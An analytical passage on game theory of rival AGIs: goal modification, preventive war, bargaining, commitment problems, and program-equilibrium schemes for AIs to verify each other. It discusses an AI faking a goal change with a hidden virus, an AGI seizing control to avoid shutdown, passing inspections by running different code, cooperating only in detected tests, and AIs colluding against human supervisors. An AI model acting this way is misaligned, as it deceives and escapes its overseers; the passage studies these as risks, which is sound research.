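An AI could also change its goals to suit the others while remaining a separate AI. Bostrom had already noted that an AI might do this to win the trust of partners who can inspect its goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argued that even a paperclip maximiser may get more paperclips this way. They gave three conditions that probably cover most such cases: the AI must expect that adopting the new goal will serve its old one better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of what it wants.

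An AI could make its promises believable by changing its goals, which would address the difficulty in the bargain between Models 6 and 8. Suppose B's help is worth 30 units to A, and A promises B a reward that would leave A 10 units worse off. If A visibly rewrites its goals so that breaking the promise would feel like a loss of 50 units, it will keep the promise, B will help, and A will end up 20 units better off by its original goals. Miller and colleagues noted that a good reputation can sometimes make promises believable too. But reputation may matter less among AIs that can rewrite themselves, since one that has cheated could regain its partners' trust by changing its goals again. An AI that could make itself honest and chose not to would also look suspicious.

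The same technique can make an AI harder to deal with. If two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, one that has made itself hate receiving less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. If both agents have done this, they will get nothing. They would have deliberately made themselves much like Clifton's unforgiving AIs.

Miller and colleagues described a more surprising danger with an alliance between a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser. Each AI weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally, because both expect the alliance to produce more of each. (With such simple weights, they could fall into the trap described above and make only whichever takes fewer resources.) They then meet a third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose war would leave the allies with 40 units of each, while giving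 in would produce 150 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. By their shared goal, war is worth 40 and giving in is worth 75. So they give in, and an AI that once wanted only paperclips ends up wanting to get rid of them, even though every step served the goal it had at the time.

The paperclip maximiser could have protected itself by adding a rule against any later change that its original goal would reject. But the thumbtack maximiser needs assurance that its partner won't easily stop valuing thumbtacks, and rules that serve the partner's old goal could weaken that assurance. A selfish AI does best by appearing to change its goal and then changing back. It might even hide a virus near its code to restore the old goal later, when its new self would no longer want this. Miller and colleagues expected AIs to spend resources searching themselves for such traps. An AI's partners would worry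 about the traps too, which reduces what it can gain by changing its goals.

How far these changes go depends on the competition. An AI that is much more powerful than everything around it has no reason to make any. If it has a few serious rivals, it might give up part of its original goal to win allies. Miller and colleagues also considered an extreme case in which many AIs compete for scarce resources, all have the same technology, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and they can't agree to limit the competition. If one AI gives half the weight of its goals to treating allies well, others will prefer an ally that gives 51%, which will lose out to one that gives 52%, and so on. Eventually the survivors care only slightly about what they originally wanted, such as making paperclips.

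Such AIs might converge on almost the same goals, but they might not if the best goals depend on what goals others have. For example, an aggressive AI does well among passive ones but badly among other aggressive ones, so both types could persist. And if every AI comes to want its own survival above all, having similar goals won't bring peace, just as it didn't for the copies that each wanted all ten survey ships.

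The extreme case needs all its conditions at once, and there is little reason to expect them among a handful of early AGIs with different hardware and owners. AIs that could coordinate might agree on a limit, such as never reducing the weight of their original goals below half. But each would be tempted to break the agreement to benefit one neighbour, in a way only that neighbour could see. The less extreme case is more plausible and more hopeful, because an AI with a few strong rivals could become a better neighbour just by pursuing its original goal intelligently.

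Rivalry between AIs with different visions of the universe, the second reason given in 2012, therefore doesn't lead to war by itself. A settlement, a shared successor or a change of goals can stop B's interference just as well as destroying B can. A paperclip maximiser would choose the option it expects to yield the most paperclips. With the figures used here, it expects 50% of the matter from a war and 60% from a settlement, so it fights only if there is another problem, such as strong spite on both sides or a settlement that B can't be trusted to keep.

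## Fear of another AI's present and future goals

Settlements like these work only if each AI knows roughly what the other wants and can do, and trusts it to keep the agreement. Without that knowledge or trust, the first reason given in 2012 applies, namely that an AI must be very sure of another's current and future goals before letting it become dangerous.

### How sure is "very sure"

Suppose AI A can either tolerate AI B or stop it, for example by disarming it. If A tolerates B, it gains 10 units, mostly from trade, if B is peaceful, but loses 90 if B is hostile and attacks. If A stops B, it gains 4 either way, since it gets some hardware but loses B's help. If q is the probability that B is peaceful, tolerance is worth 10q − 90(1 − q) on average, or 100q − 90. This is more than the 4 units from stopping B only if q is above 94%.

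If a hostile B would take 990 units instead of 90, A has to be more than 99.4% sure that B isn't hostile before tolerating it. An AI that is 98% sure should tolerate B when 90 units are at stake and stop it when 990 are. The threshold also depends on how well A would do by stopping B. If B would resist and stopping it would leave A 20 units worse off, A should tolerate B when it is more than 70% sure with 90 units at stake, or more than 97% sure with 990.

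A may also have an option between fully trusting B and stopping it. Suppose A can give up 1 unit to limit what B can reach, which reduces the loss from an attack to 30. With the original figures, A should trust B fully if its confidence in B is above about 98%, take precautions between 87.5% and 98%, and stop B only below 87.5%. So an AI that is far from "very sure" about another AI can still have good reason to leave it running.

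An attack would hurt A, but an AI with hostile goals won't necessarily attack. Suppose B has a 20% chance of being hostile, but three out of four hostile AIs would accept a settlement that left A with 5 units. Tolerance is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.15 × 5 − 0.05 × 90, or 4.25, slightly more than stopping B. A's decision therefore depends on how sure it is of B's behaviour, rather than how sure it is of B's goals, which is the focus of the 2012 argument.

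In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous A. Nobody argues that even if 99% of AGIs prefer to cooperate, their preference is meaningless because a single rogue forces all the others to attack first. But at 99% confidence, tolerating B is worth 9 units if the possible loss is 90, more than twice as much as stopping it. Tolerance is worth nothing if the possible loss is 990, so the essay's conclusion holds only if the stakes are very high.

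The claim looks stronger for a large group. If each of 100 AGIs has a 1% chance of being a rogue, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. But this is no reason for A to attack the others indiscriminately, because nearly all of them are peaceful and could help A against the rogue. They would be useless as allies only if the rogue could destroy everyone before they had time to respond, which is roughly what the writer A. Nobody expects.

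### Fear of being feared

A peaceful AI might also attack because it is afraid. Suppose A knows that 97% of AIs have peaceful goals. This is above the 94% threshold, so A would tolerate B. But if a peaceful AI strikes out of fear 5% of the time, the chance that B won't attack is 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92%. This is below the threshold, so A strikes. If B is peaceful and knows how A reasons, it has an even stronger reason to strike than A did.

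In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Schelling (1958) examined the idea that a small initial probability of attack grows through a "multiplier" effect, as each side fears what the other fears. He wanted to know whether this could happen to two rational players who understood their predicament, and not just to people who panic.

How far the fear spreads depends on how sure each AI needs to be that another will stay peaceful. Suppose that 5 out of every 100 peaceful AIs need to be more than 97% sure, so they strike at once. Another 30, like A, need to be between 92% and 97% sure. They strike too once they allow for the first 5, and the chance that a given AI stays peaceful falls to 63%. Every AI that needs to be more than 63% sure now has a reason to strike. If none of the peaceful AIs had needed to be between 92% and 97% sure, only the first 5 would have struck.

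Even if A is certain that B is peaceful, A might still expect an attack, because B may wrongly think A is hostile. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), Schelling listed ways war might start inadvertently, including "a correct apprehension of the enemy's misapprehension of ours". For A to be safe, A and B must therefore know each other's goals, and each must know that the other knows.

This fear is most dangerous when the side that strikes first can't be punished for it. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a summary of Schelling's book, compares two gunslingers with two nuclear powers. A gunslinger who doesn't shoot first will probably die before she can shoot back, so she has to fire as soon as she thinks the other is about to. Nuclear powers that could each retaliate after an attack don't have this reason to strike quickly.

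AGIs could be vulnerable to a first strike or able to survive one. A cyberattack might take seconds, but an AGI can keep copies of itself in many places. If B's hidden copies would retaliate and leave A 50 units worse off, A should tolerate B at anything above 40%. A benefits if B has secure backups, because B is under less pressure to strike first if it could survive an attack. As A. Nobody accepts, an attacker would have to find every backup and might delay until it could. An AGI that can't be sure of finding them all could delay forever.

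Accidents add to the danger. Schelling thought inadvertent war more likely during a crisis, when forces are on alert and each side is ready to act quickly. AIs might be ready to act within a fraction of a second, leaving little time to recognise a false alarm. He also warned against taking comfort from crises that ended well, since surviving one round of Russian roulette does little to show that the game is safe. Two AIs would have about a 78% chance of getting through 12 crises without war even if each crisis carried a 2% risk.

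### A formal model of confrontation

An AI's fear of being switched off can also give it a reason to attack. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AGI that earns one unit of reward at each step while it runs. At each step, its human overseers shut it down permanently with probability p. The AGI can end this risk by seizing control, but it then loses C units of reward and the reward for that step. Its discount factor γ is the weight it gives the next step's reward relative to the present one's.

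Staying peaceful is worth 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p)) to the AGI, where γ is its discount factor and p is the risk of shutdown per step. Seizing control is worth γ ÷ (1 − γ) − C, where C is the value used up in doing so. With γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, these come to 50.25 and 99 − C, so the AGI seizes control if C is less than 48.75. A less patient AGI, with γ at 0.9, would give up at most about 3.74 units to escape a 10% risk.

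Saklakov then let the people respond. He argued that if the AGI would lose nothing by seizing control, and both sides know this, no stable peace exists, because the people do better to shut it down first. Peace can last if the AGI would lose by seizing control, which he thought could be true because its goals included a strong aversion to harming people, or because a takeover would require too many resources or would likely fail.

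The model applies to two AIs if B replaces the people, but two of its assumptions then become important. Saklakov assumed that the attempt always succeeds. The patient AGI needs at least a 51% chance of success if failure would leave it with nothing, even when the attempt uses no resources beyond the lost step. An AGI facing an equal may not have such a chance.

He also kept the risk of shutdown fixed, although he noted that it could depend on what each side expects. If B would never disable A, staying peaceful is worth 100 to A and attacking is worth at most 99. Lowering the risk to 0.1% per step reduces the most A would give up in an attack from 48.75 units to about 8. This weakens the model's argument against peace, because A may want to attack only because it expects B to disable it. If B could convince A that it would never do so, both might lose their reason to act against each other.

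Saklakov conjectured that, among several AGIs, just one with nothing to lose by seizing power could draw all the others into conflict. He didn't prove this, and the others might do better to unite against that one, which is also a difficulty for A. Nobody's claim about the single rogue.

### Why rational AIs might not agree on who would win

The best reply to the 2012 argument is that even if B is thoroughly hostile, the two AIs could work out who would probably win a war and agree to divide things accordingly. This works only if B keeps the agreement and each side knows how strong the other is.

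AIs often won't know each other's strength. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, and war would lose each of them 0.1. A knows whether it is strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. B thinks there is a 25% chance that A is strong. A strong A would accept anything above 0.7, and a weak A anything above 0.3. If B offers slightly more than 0.7, it keeps almost 0.3 for certain. If it offers slightly more than 0.3, it has a 75% chance of keeping almost 0.7 and a 25% chance of a war worth 0.1 to it. The smaller offer is worth about 0.55 to B on average, so B makes it and accepts the risk of war.

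Powell called this a risk-return trade-off, in which a more generous offer makes war less likely but leaves less for the side making it. B hasn't made a mistake, because the smaller offer is its better choice as long as it thinks the chance that A is strong is below two thirds. A strong A would like to tell B that it is strong and avoid the war. But a weak A would say the same thing to get a better offer, so B can't rely on what A says.

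A could try to prove its strength. Clifton described an argument from economics that when private information can be proven, everyone may end up revealing it. The strongest AIs reveal their strength because this persuades others to give way. The next strongest then reveal theirs to avoid looking weaker than they are, and so on. Something similar could happen with goals, since a peaceful AI would want to prove that it was peaceful, and others would become suspicious of any AI that didn't.

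The argument fails if an AI weakens itself by proving its strength. Suppose A is strong because it has found a flaw in B's software. If A shows B the flaw, B repairs it, and A is no longer strong. Clifton gave the similar example of a secret military technology. A would want to reveal how likely it was to win without revealing why, which may be difficult.

AIs might also read the same evidence differently. Goldstein argued in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that people and AIs of roughly equal power could easily disagree about their chances in a war. In the example above, if A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks A's chance is 40%, A demands at least 0.7 of the prize and B concedes at most 0.5. War therefore becomes likely even though it would leave both worse off.

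Goldstein gave many reasons for expecting such disagreements. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. People can't see how a trained AI will pursue its goals, and it may behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar circumstances. A war between people and AIs would have no precedent, and weapons that kill people might do nothing to machines. People might also be overconfident because they think of AIs as docile tools, and the two sides may analyse evidence in different ways.

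Only some of these reasons apply to two AIs. They too would have no earlier wars to learn from, and each might find the other's inner workings just as hard to understand. But they would run on similar hardware and make decisions at similar speeds, and neither would be likely to mistake the other for a docile tool. AIs that one company had trained similarly might also make similar forecasts. Two rational AIs that heard each other's honest estimates would have reason to reconsider their own, so the main obstacle would be the temptation to bluff.

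Bluffing tends to get harder over time. Powell cited Fearon's finding that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's abilities and resolve quite well. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, so something other than mistaken estimates must be keeping such wars going.

### When the other AI will be stronger later

B's goals could also change. Suppose B is certainly peaceful today but has a 1% chance of turning hostile each time it rewrites itself. After seven rewrites, A can be only about 93% sure that B is still peaceful, below the 94% threshold. B may want to keep its present goals, but it could fail, or its owners could retrain it.

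This alone doesn't give A a reason to attack today. If A would notice the change and could still stop B as easily as before, it can trade with B in the meantime. A has to worry now only if it would notice too late, or if B would by then be too powerful for A to stop.

B's future power can be enough to cause a war, even if B's goals never change and both sides know everything about each other. Suppose there is a prize worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. A would win a war today with probability 0.7, and the winner would take both prizes. If A waits, B will grow stronger, and A's chance of winning will fall to 0.2. In a war, each side loses 0.1 for every prize still undecided, which is 0.2 today.

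Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2, or 1.2, to A. To keep the peace, B can offer A all of the first prize. But when the second prize arrives, fighting will be worth only 0.2 − 0.1, or 0.1, to A, so B will give up no more than 0.1 of that prize. Peace is worth at most 1.1 to A, which is less than 1.2, so A attacks.

Both AIs would prefer a peaceful deal. War is worth 1.2 to A and 0.4 to B, while peace leaves them 2 to share, so they could agree on 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B. B would then have to give up the whole first prize and 0.4 of the second. It can promise the 0.4 today, but once it is strong it will have no reason to hand over more than 0.1. B can't make up the difference today, because it is already offering the entire first prize. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same problem between states. The rising state would like to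 promise not to exploit the other later, and the other would like to accept, but both know that the promise will be worthless.

This result depends partly on who sets the terms for the second prize. The example assumes that B does. If A did, it could demand up to 0.3, since B would expect only 0.7 from a war.

| A's later chance of winning | Who sets the later terms | Most that A can get from peace | Value to A of fighting now |
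|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | B | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | A | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | B | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | A | 1.15 | 1.2 |

If A's later chance of winning is 0.2, a strong enough bargaining position can keep the peace. If it is 0.05, A attacks no matter who sets the terms. Powell found that bargaining must break down if the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides would save by staying at peace. In the example, peace saves 0.4, and B could secure 0.4 by fighting today. If A's chance fell to 0.2, B could later secure 0.7, a rise of 0.3, which is less than peace saves. If A's chance fell to 0.05, B could later secure 0.85, a rise of 0.45, which is more than peace saves.

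Powell also considered a case where the prize arrives every period, indefinitely, and power shifts only once, after the first period. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a sufficiently patient state attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys only a twentieth, a fall of about 5 points is enough. This could matter for AIs because a precise cyberattack might destroy much less than an ordinary war, which would make smaller shifts in power dangerous.

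### Why fast growth is worse

If B grows slowly, A stays strong enough to insist on its share for longer. Suppose there are three prizes and, as before, A's chance of winning a fight falls from 0.7 to 0.2. Fighting at once is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3, or 1.8, to A. If its chance drops to 0.2 before the second prize arrives, fighting for the last two is worth only 0.2. Even if A got the whole first prize, it would expect a total of only 1.2, so it attacks at once.

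Suppose instead that A's chance drops to 0.55 before the second prize and to 0.2 before the third. At the second stage, A could still get 0.9 by fighting for what remains. B has to concede that much, so A can get up to 1.9 without fighting and has no reason to attack. A ends up equally weak in both cases, but the slower fall gives B time to compensate A.

Monteiro and Debs (2018) noted in *An Economic Theory of War* that large, rapid economic shifts between states are extremely rare. Goldstein thought such shifts could be common for AIs. Their abilities tend to improve as they get more data and computing power, some skills may appear suddenly, and AIs that improve AIs could speed up their own progress. A rapid shift gives the declining side less time to find allies or reach an agreement. A rising power that expects an attack may strike first.

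In Goldstein's example, AIs grow stronger while people stay much the same. Two AIs might both improve, so their relative strength matters. If A and B both double in power every six months, neither has a reason to attack before the other overtakes it. But if they start out equal and A doubles only once a year, B will be four times as strong as A after two years. An AI that refuses to improve itself because it fears its own successor, as Salib imagined, would fall behind even faster, giving it more reason to attack an AI that does improve itself.

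A could ask B to stop improving itself, but this agreement would also change their relative power. Goldstein pointed out that an AI allowed to improve a little becomes a little stronger, and that an AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker. He compared these disputes to the one over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage. The problem could be worse between AIs because they would often be dividing hardware. If B gave A a data centre to compensate for B's growth, A could use it to attack B.

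The fear that another side will strike first has much the same structure. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain Powell's point that a first-strike advantage acts like a large, rapid shift in power, because a side that holds back lets the other take the advantage. A may therefore face a preventive war even if B isn't growing more powerful, because whoever moves first will probably win.

None of this makes an attack inevitable. Goldstein noted that a rising power doing well from trade may have less reason to demand new terms, and that the motive for preventive war is weaker if the rising side's growth is limited. In the two-prize example, A would also keep the peace if it lost 0.4 instead of 0.2 by fighting today.

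### Why capable AGIs might still fight

More intelligence might seem to solve these problems. To see whether it would, Clifton listed the reasons why rational agents might end up with an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative. He considered the list "exhaustive, except for a few implausible edge cases". In full, it contains six causes:

- The agents have private information that they can't or won't reveal.
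- They can't make binding promises.
- They want something that can't be divided, and they have no way to draw lots for it.
- They settle into a pattern that is bad for everyone, though a better one was available and each is choosing well given what the others do.
- They misjudge each other's choices, like two drivers who each keep going because they expect the other to swerve.
- One of them refuses to cooperate because it thinks the other may punish cooperation.

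Clifton's argument that the list is complete starts with agents that have no secrets. Game theorists have shown that if such agents can make promises that depend on each other's promises, and can draw lots together, they can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. If no stable and efficient outcome exists, the agents must lack at least one of these three conditions. If one exists and they still miss it, they must have settled for something worse or misjudged each other. Clifton called the argument informal and thought the fourth and sixth causes unlikely. The list also leaves out agents that lose nothing by fighting, such as very spiteful ones.

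The fear described in 2012 combines several of these causes. A's doubts about B's current goals are a problem of private information. A's doubts about what B will later want or be able to do are a problem of promises, since B can't bind its future self. The gunslingers also have a problem of promises, because both would put down their guns if each could be sure the other would.

Goldstein also worried about misjudged choices, particularly once a war has begun. In one of his examples, two sides that both fight a limited war get 0.4 each, and two that both fight a total war get 0.1 each. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3, so a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. People often limit wars by relying on obvious boundaries, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no cities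 or civilians for people to spare in return, so Goldstein feared that a war between AIs and people could escalate without limit.

This worry is weaker for two AIs. Each has data centres, backups and perhaps stored copies that take no part in the fighting, so either could offer to spare the other's if its own were spared. But they would have no shared history from which to judge which boundaries the other would recognise.

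AGIs may be better than people at proving what they want and binding themselves to agreements. Clifton gave three reasons why this might not be enough:

- Making itself easier to inspect could slow an AGI down. If B spends a year rebuilding itself so that others can read its goals, a rival that spent the year getting stronger may then be able to defeat it.
- AIs may be able to start a destructive war before they can examine each other's minds or design trustworthy successors. The first AGIs might then be no better than people at solving these problems.
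- Some facts about a very complex AGI may be impossible to summarise. The only way to find out how willing it is to fight might be to run expensive simulations of it in many situations, and even then others might not be able to tell whether it had revealed its true self.

The first two reasons apply mainly to the early years of AGI, while the third could still apply to much later civilisations of AIs. AIs' relative power may also change fastest in the early years, so the pressure to attack a rival before it grows could be greatest when AIs are least able to make each other reliable promises.

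## How AIs could check each other's goals and keep promises

An AI is a program, so another AI that doubts its goals or promises could in principle read, copy, or run it to see what it does. One AI might be able to show another the code that will make its decisions, whereas a state can't show its rivals what its next government will decide.

The simplest test of this idea is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B interact only once. Each can cooperate by leaving the other's data centre alone or defect by sabotaging it, and each must choose without knowing the other's choice. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

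| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each get one unit more by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each by cooperating. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that a one-sided commitment doesn't help. If B bound itself to cooperate, A would defect and get 3. B needs a way to promise that it will cooperate only if A does.

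Some game theorists have argued since the 1960s that two rational players in the same position must reach the same answer, so each should cooperate. Exact copies might rely on this reasoning, but AIs with different designs would want better evidence.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the game in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program reads the other's code before choosing. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own program.

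*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program, proposed by Tennenholtz, that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If A and B both submit it, they get 2 each. A has to choose its program before B's program reads it, so if A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. A therefore has no reason to switch.

This program is fragile because it compares text rather than behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that it would defect against a copy of itself that differed only by a comment, which doesn't affect what a program does. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared a world of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A program could carry a list of others it accepts,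 but somebody would have to examine each one beforehand. Two companies that trained AGIs separately would almost never produce identical ones.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. The opponent can have different code or use a different programming language.

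FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. If its axioms prove only true statements, it therefore never cooperates with an opponent that defects. For example, a program that always defects can't exploit FairBot, because FairBot finds no proof that the program will cooperate and so defects too.

It is harder to see what two FairBots do. Each is looking for a proof about the other, whose choice depends on finding a proof about the first. They might seem bound to search forever or give up. Löb's theorem, which kept Mapper from proving that its successor's proofs were reliable, solves the problem here. Call the two programs F and G:

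1. F's code shows that if there is a proof that G cooperates, F cooperates. G's code shows the same about F.
2. A proof that both cooperate would contain a proof about each of them. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do.
3. Step 2 follows from the code alone, so the axioms can prove it.
4. Löb's theorem turns this conditional statement into an unconditional one, so the axioms can also prove that both cooperate.
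5. F and G each find the proof and cooperate.

The same argument doesn't make them defect, because neither program is looking for a proof of defection.

A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, used a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to show that two such programs still cooperate if they search far enough. When the researchers asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect.

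Critch and colleagues also studied a program that seems kinder, because it cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect. Two of these trusting programs defect against each other and get 1 each, while two wary programs get 2 each. If there is a proof that both trusting programs defect, each finds it and defects. By Löb's theorem, this guarantees that such a proof exists. If the programs could search only very short proofs, they would miss this one and cooperate. Two AIs that have stayed at peace because neither could tell what the other would do might therefore start fighting once they could read each other's code. Critch and colleagues suggested institutions about to become more transparent should first switch from the trusting policy to the wary one.

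Even very short programs can be hard to predict. Critch and colleagues conjectured that a wary program would exploit a trusting one, but they couldn't prove what would happen, even though each program is only about five lines long. Four years later, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled the question in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, using software to check their proofs.

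FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a mistake and designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it exploits opponents that never retaliate. An AGI known for unconditional kindness might therefore do worse among such programs than one that visibly punishes defection.

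FairBot works without information about its opponent's goals. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser could both use it, and each would check only what the other would do. This suits A, which needs to be sure of B's behaviour rather than B's goals. However, the proof covers only a single decision. Barasz and colleagues also asked whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents would cooperate in real one-shot dilemmas, and answered "no, not yet". Their setup assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code, and the proofs could take impossibly long to find.

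### Running the other program

An AI could also run its opponent's program to see what it does. If both programs did this, A's program would run B's, which would run A's, and so on without end. Oesterheld solves this by having each program cooperate immediately with a small probability, and otherwise run its opponent's program and copy the result.

Suppose the small probability is 5%. When two such programs meet, the chain contains 20 programs on average, counting the original. The last one cooperates, the one that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the original, so both AIs cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, the program cooperates 5% of the time. That opponent gets 1.1 units on average, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld compared this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's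 last move.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) noted that this method is easy to implement and works even on programs that are hard to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. The two AIs don't need to use the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs like Oesterheld's can cooperate with ones that rely on proofs.

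The method is harder to use with three AIs, because each program has to simulate two others. With the same 5% chance of stopping, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so their number can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop. They also proved that programs without shared randomness can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's approach allows.

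Simulation also fails if a program can tell that another program is running it as a test, because it could then cooperate in the test and defect in the real game. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) therefore designed their programs so that none can tell how far down the chain of simulations it is. This may be harder to arrange for an AGI, which might notice that a simulation is simpler than the real world.

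### Promises that depend on other promises

The programs above are all conditional commitments, which can do more than solve the prisoner's dilemma. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* that, in two-player games, voluntary conditional commitments can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure for itself.

In the earlier example, A attacks because a rising B can't credibly promise it 0.4 of a later prize. B could run a program that will hand over that share if A doesn't attack, and A could run one that will hold back if B's program contains this promise. Each AI would then do better than it would in a war. B's goals could change later without harming A, as long as B still hands over the share.

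This helps with the demand to be sure of another AI's future goals, but only if B can't delete the promise when it rewrites its code. The promise must also cover B's copies and successors, or B could hand all its hardware to a new AI that had promised nothing. Proving that no successor will ever break the promise raises the same difficulties that Mapper had with its own successor.

Conditional commitments also do not ensure that the AIs choose a good outcome. Mutual defection is still a program equilibrium, since an AI gains nothing by cooperating with a program that always defects. When many settlements are possible, a wide range of them can be stable, and each AI will prefer a different one.

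### Revealing secrets on condition

The results so far assume that the AIs know everything relevant about the game. DiGiovanni and Clifton extended them to AIs with secrets, using an example about two countries that also applies to A and B.

In the earlier example of private information, B offered A slightly more than 0.3 of the prize, and a strong A went to war for an expected 0.7. Suppose A can prove its strength by letting B inspect it, but the inspection would also reveal which of A's two data centres has a weak point. If B sabotaged that one, B would gain 0.1 and A would lose 0.15, but B would lose 0.2 if it attacked the wrong one. B wouldn't risk guessing, but it would sabotage the weak data centre after an inspection. A strong A would get an offer of about 0.7 and then lose 0.15 to sabotage, so it does better to refuse the inspection and fight.

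A could instead reveal its secrets only to a program that B has committed to and that won't misuse them. Suppose B's program leaves the weak point alone and gives A 0.72 if A is strong or 0.32 if A is weak. Either way, A now gets slightly more than before. B gets 0.58 on average, compared with about 0.55 when it made the small offer and risked a war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that conditional commitments and disclosure can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player does at least as well as it could if the others punished it. In their construction, players that submit the agreed programs share their private information and carry out the agreement. If one player submits a different program, the others share their private information only with each other and jointly punish that player.

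They also gave a version that, like Oesterheld's program, responds to what other programs do rather than exactly how they are written. It sometimes discloses and cooperates unconditionally to avoid an endless chain. If it does so with probability 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

An AI that shares its code with another AI might reveal its secrets before the other has promised anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested that AIs could avoid this by placing copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies can read each other completely but can't act outside the box. They check each other's commitments and report only what the original AIs have agreed to share. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it. One AI could then learn that the other is strong without learning its weak point.

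This comes closest to revealing an AI's present goals, since A's copy could study all of B's copy, including how it responds in situations that haven't arisen yet. It could also check whether anything would stop B from changing its goals later. The AIs wouldn't need a third party to negotiate for them, but both would have to trust the box. If B built it, A would want to inspect the box too.

### What an inspection can miss

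An imperfect inspection can still be useful. Suppose A is 80% sure that B is peaceful, and the inspection clears every peaceful AI and catches nine out of ten hostile ones. If B passes, A can be about 97.6% sure that B is peaceful. This is above the 94% that A needed to tolerate B when a hostile B would take 90 units, but below the 99.4% needed when it would take 990. To reach 99.4%, the inspection would have to catch nearly 98% of hostile AIs. Adding a second inspection that also caught nine out of ten would be enough if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, but it would add nothing if every hostile AI that fooled the first also fooled the second.

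B could pass any number of inspections by showing A one program and running another. DiGiovanni and Clifton identified this as a practical obstacle to their scheme. A would have to inspect B's machines as well as its code, and B might own machines that A doesn't know about. B could also send a peaceful copy to the secure box while the original kept different goals.

A may learn very little even from the right code. DiGiovanni and Clifton warned that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its numerical parameters. AIs from different developers might not be able to understand each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for this together. A can run the network without understanding it, but will only learn how it behaves in the situations A thinks of testing. Visible code doesn't guarantee honesty either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025)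 reported that language models playing games with readable programs both cooperated and deceived.

B could also turn hostile when it rewrites itself after passing A's inspection. A could inspect B again after each rewrite, but this helps only while A is still strong enough to stop B.

Inspection can endanger B by showing its rivals how to attack it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested keeping the code that governs an AI's strategy separate from its private information, so that others could read the code without seeing the information. This would be difficult if a network had learned both together. Clifton also warned that early AGIs may be able to fight before they can carry out any of these checks. DiGiovanni and Clifton described their scheme as an idealised standard that neither human institutions nor AI systems could yet meet.

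Still, partial transparency may be better than none. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that receive only probabilities about which program they are facing. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency made more cooperation possible, and it also led to more cooperation when successful programs became more common over time. This result worried them because people may rely on AIs to challenge and report each other. Two AIs that could each see that the other would keep quiet might collude against the people supervising them.

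### Commitment races

AIs that can make unbreakable promises also have a reason to make them too early. In the earlier dispute over a star system, both AIs would rather accept any settlement that gave A between 50% and 70% than fight a war. Suppose each AI can either stay flexible or bind itself to a demand, which is 69% for A and 49% for B. A flexible AI accepts whatever a bound one leaves it, since this is slightly better than war. If both stay flexible, they settle on 60% for A and 40% for B.

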